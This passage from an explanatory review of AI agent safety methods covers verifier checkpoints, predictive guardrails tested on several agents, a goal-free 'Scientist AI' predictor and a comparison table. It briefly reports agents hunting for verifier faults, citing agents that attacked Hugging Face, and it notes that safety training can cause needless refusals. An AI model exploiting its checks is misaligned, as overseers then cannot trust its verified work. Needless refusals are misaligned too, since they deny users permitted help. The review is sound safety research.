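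Suppose a verifier examines the work after every block of *m* steps. If the block is wrong, the agent returns to the last good state and tries again. Each attempt succeeds with probability *g* = *p^m*, where *p* is the chance of getting a step right, so a block takes 1/*g* attempts on average. With a perfect verifier and unlimited attempts, the agent always finishes, and a task of *n* steps takes an average of *n*/*g* steps, including retries. At 99% accuracy per step, a 1,000-step task takes an average of 1,106 steps with blocks of ten, 2,732 with blocks of 100, and 23 million if the verifier checks only at the end.

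Very short blocks require many checks. If a check takes as much work as ten steps, a block length of about 27 steps minimizes the total work in this example.

Real verifiers make mistakes. Let *b* be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong block, and *a* the chance that it rejects a correct one. The chance that an accepted block is correct is then

$$r = \frac{g(1-a)}{g(1-a) + (1-g)\,b}$$

and the whole task succeeds with probability *r*^(*n*/*m*). The table gives the results for 1,000 steps at 99% accuracy when *a* is zero.

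| Block length | Success if the verifier misses 1 wrong block in 100 | Success if it misses 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 90% | 35% |
| 100 steps | 84% | 20% |
| 1,000 steps | 0.4% | 0.04% |

Even the weaker verifier greatly raises the chance of success, but making the blocks shorter soon stops helping. If it checked every step, the chance of success would still be only 36%, because the verifier misses one mistake in ten. Wrongly rejecting correct work matters less. If the weaker verifier also rejected one correct block in ten, the chance of success with ten-step blocks would fall from 35% to 31%, and the agent would need more attempts.

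The calculation assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success. If an agent always gets a certain block wrong, retrying only gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake. A verifier that misses one wrong block in ten will accept a wrong version within five attempts 41% of the time, and will eventually accept one if the retries continue. Operators should therefore limit the number of attempts and then bring in a person. The danger is greater if the agent looks for faults in the verifier, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

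Going back to a checkpoint also removes the failed attempt from the agent's record, so the agent has fewer of its own mistakes to copy. But this works only for actions that can be undone, such as editing a file, and not for ones like sending an email. Operators can have agents work on copies and save irreversible actions for the end, when a person can approve them together. They still have to review the work as a whole, since an agent can drift even when each block of work looks acceptable.

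### Predicting harm before acting

A predictive guardrail is meant to catch harm before it happens by using a second model, called a world model, to predict the consequences of each action the agent proposes. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether such predictions help, whether they are reliable, and whether agents use them.

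To answer the first question, they tested four language models on digital office work and simulated household tasks. In one condition, the agent had no predictions. In another, it could consult the world model but was free to ignore it. In the strictest condition, the guardrail checked proposed actions, blocked those that seemed dangerous and made the agent revise them. The table shows scores from 0 to 100 for following safety rules in the office work.

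| Agent | No predictions | Optional predictions | Mandatory check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 |

The mandatory check improved safety for all four agents here, a more encouraging result than the paper's title suggests. But GLM's task-completion score fell by 8 points and GPT-5.6-Terra's by almost 5. In the household tasks, the check raised Gemini's share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe from 20% to 33%, but lowered that share for the other three agents. Compared with making no predictions, the check used about six times as many tokens in the digital work and three times as many in the household tasks.

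To test reliability, Zhao and colleagues had seven models predict risks in recorded runs, up to six actions ahead in the digital work and three in the household tasks. Several models caught far fewer of the risky actions when predicting beyond the next action, even though their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Accuracy is misleading here because most actions are safe. If 5% of actions are risky, a model that always predicts safety is 95% accurate and catches no risks. Six actions also cover only a very short part of a run that may last for hours.

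The third question was whether agents respond to the content of the predictions. When agents doing digital work consulted the world model, they changed their action about 90% of the time, but this improved safety in at most 20% of cases. The researchers then altered the predictions that Qwen received under the mandatory check. Irrelevant text raised its safety score by a further 3.5 points but lowered task completion by 10.5. Reversing the predictions raised safety to 90.1 and cut task completion to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so some of the apparent benefit of a guardrail may come from hindering the agent's work.

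In another test, the researchers first ran each proposed action in a sandbox and used the real result in place of a prediction. Qwen scored 84.7 on safety, about the same as with ordinary predictions, and still broke rules later in its runs. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing checkpoints, and it suggests that accurate checks of single steps don't make a whole run safe.

### A predictor with no goals

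A guardrail built from an ordinary language model might share the faults of the agent it checks. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper therefore proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more formal argument that such a predictor would be safe. They want it to approximate the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from reasonable initial beliefs and updating them on all the data. Two features of its training are meant to keep it from acquiring goals:

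1. The training data separate facts from claims. Most text goes in as a record that someone said something, so the predictor learns to explain why people say things instead of learning to talk like them.
2. Nothing that happens as a result of a prediction ever affects training. The predictor gets no reward for pleasing users or for bringing about any outcome.

Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates how much the answer would raise the log-odds of harm compared with staying silent. For example, if the probability of harm is 0.1% if the system stays silent and 1% if it answers, the log-odds rise by about 2.3. The system withholds the answer if the rise exceeds a set threshold.

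The safety argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To cause serious harm despite this check, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions.
2. Among all the predictors that training could produce, very few make such coordinated errors.
3. Training has no direct reason to favour those few, because it never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.
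4. Therefore training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

Bengio and colleagues turn this into a mathematical bound, but the bound is only as strong as the second and third premises. If a predictor had to make 100 independent errors, each with a one in ten chance, the probability of making them all would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If a single learned habit could produce all 100 errors, the probability might be closer to one in ten. They argue that such habits are rare among possible predictors and that training would favour one only by accident. This is plausible, but emergent misalignment shows that training can produce a broad pattern of bad behaviour that nobody directly rewarded.

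The argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people who misuse an honest predictor. It defines safety relative to what an ideal reasoner could infer from the available data, so a danger that the data don't reveal can still go undetected. The researchers specify what the process for separating facts from claims must achieve, but haven't provided a complete algorithm for it.

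Even a perfectly honest predictor wouldn't solve all the problems that Zhao and colleagues found. It could still be poor at predicting harm many steps ahead, and an agent could learn little from its warnings. A mandatory check reduces the second problem because the agent can't overrule it, but the agent may then complete fewer tasks.

### The methods compared

| Method | Source of unpredictability | Evidence | Main weakness |
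|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency training | Irrelevant changes to a prompt | Cut successful jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9% in one test | Can reinforce bad behaviour and cause needless refusals |
| Entropy-rate penalty | Behaviour that is hard to follow | Nearly halved the squared error in predicting the next state on a simulated highway | Predictable behaviour may still be unsafe; tested on simple control tasks |
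| Energy-based fine-tuning | Errors that build up in generated text | Better programming scores and a closer match to real text | Tested only on small models, with eight-token continuations in training |
| Stopping or asking for help | Unfamiliar situations | Safety up 0.40 on a three-point scale, helpfulness down 0.03 | Agents often fail to recognise unfamiliar situations, and people have limited time |
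| Checkpoints | Errors that build up over a run | Mostly calculation; checking single steps in a sandbox didn't prevent later violations | Needs a good verifier and reversible actions |
| Predictive guardrails | Unforeseen consequences | A mandatory check improved safety for all four agents in digital work, but for only one in household tasks | Poor at looking several actions ahead; higher cost and sometimes fewer completed tasks |
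| Non-agentic predictor | Hidden goals in the system that makes the forecasts | A mathematical argument | Depends on unproven assumptions about training |
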